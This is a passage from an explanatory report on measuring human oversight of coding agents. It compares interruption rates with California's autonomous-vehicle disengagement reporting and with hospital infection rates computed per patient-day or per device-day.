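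Raw counts also reveal commercial information. Totals show how many people use a product and how fast it is growing, and token counts nearly reveal what those people spend. Zhu and colleagues used token counts to estimate that the work in TraceLab would have cost about $40,400 at the providers' list prices, with an average of $9.70 per session and a median of $0.61. Figures like these would be useful to a competitor setting prices.

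A company could avoid revealing its totals by drawing 100,000 sessions at random and publishing the counts for only those, which would give nearly the same ratios. Competitors could still see how many calls the agent makes per session, but anyone can learn something about that by using the product.

### What happened with disengagements per mile

Makers of driverless cars have long had a common unit, the mile. California's 2018 rules required companies testing these cars to report every year how many miles the cars drove in autonomous mode, and when and why that mode had to be disengaged. Dividing the number of disengagements by the number of miles gave a rate that resembles interruptions per tool call.

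Everyone used the same unit, but what counted as a disengagement was open to interpretation. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old reporting duty as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

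In a hypothetical case, two companies each drive 100,000 miles, and each company's test drivers take over 200 times, including 20 times because safety required it. If one company reports every takeover and the other reports only the 20, their rates are 2 and 0.2 per 1,000 miles. Analysts of coding agents face the same choice between counting every interruption and counting only those that correct a mistake.

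Companies also drove in different places. Suppose a car has 10 disengagements per 1,000 miles on city streets and 1 on freeways. A company that does 80% of its driving in the city would report 8.2 per 1,000 miles, and one that does 20% there would report 2.8, even if they used identical cars. An analyst could adjust for this as for task mix, but would need mileage and disengagement counts for each type of road.

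The opportunity to disengage varied too. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the California State Assembly, and 4.192 million of those were driverless. A test driver behind the wheel can take over at the first doubt, which nobody inside a driverless car can do. Companies also didn't have to report disengagements that happened while driving under a deployment permit, which lets them run a commercial service. Waymo, which has one, drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, so the reports may have left out a large part of the driving.

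Another objection is that a company could improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous.

The reports were still somewhat useful. Crashes are too rare to reveal much about a company that tests only a few cars, while disengagements are more frequent and can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. The reports also gave the reasons for disengagements. If a company kept the same definition and routes, a falling rate was some evidence of progress, though it couldn't support a comparison with another company. A broad definition that counted every deactivation also left companies less room to decide which ones mattered.

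The DMV nevertheless dropped the reports in the rules it finalised on 28 April 2026, on the grounds that they gave no meaningful insight into safety. People who commented on the draft had argued for a narrower measure that would leave out routine deactivations. The new rules require several kinds of data instead:

| What companies report | What counts | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue until a person retrieves or drives it | Testing and deployment |
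| Hard braking | On roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, the car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by 3 m/s or more | Testing |
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Distance | Total vehicle miles travelled | Testing and deployment |
| Crashes | Crash reports in the federal format | Testing and deployment |

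Some of the new provisions applied immediately and others take effect in stages, as Autonomous Vehicle International reports.

Companies have little discretion over what counts as hard braking, because sensors can measure both the force and the loss of speed. An equivalent for coding agents might be a command that deletes more than a fixed number of files. The system-failure rule leaves more room for interpretation. If a test driver takes over because the car is hesitating at a junction, someone has to decide whether the hesitation was a malfunction. Hard braking per mile still depends on traffic and the choice of roads, so the new figures will also need adjusting for driving conditions.

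### Infections in hospital wards

Hospitals show why even well-defined events can need more than one divisor. A central line is a tube that delivers drugs or fluids into a large vein, and it can cause a bloodstream infection. Hospitals can divide infections by patient-days, the total days patients spend on the ward, or by device-days, which include only days when a patient has a line. In this invented example, the two wards have equally many patient-days:

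| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 4 | 2 |
| Patient-days | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Device-days | 800 | 200 |
| Infections per 1,000 patient-days | 4 | 2 |
| Infections per 1,000 device-days | 5 | 10 |

Ward B has the lower rate per patient-day because it uses far fewer lines, but each day with a line is twice as risky there. Device-days are better for judging how safely staff handle the lines because they leave out days without a line, much as a count of state-changing actions leaves out calls that couldn't have changed anything.

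But dividing by device-days can hide an improvement. Suppose ward A stops using lines that patients don't need, which removes 300 device-days and prevents one infection. Its infection rate falls from 4 to 3 per 1,000 patient-days but rises from 5 to 6 per 1,000 device-days. An allow-rule for harmless commands can distort an approval rate in the same way.
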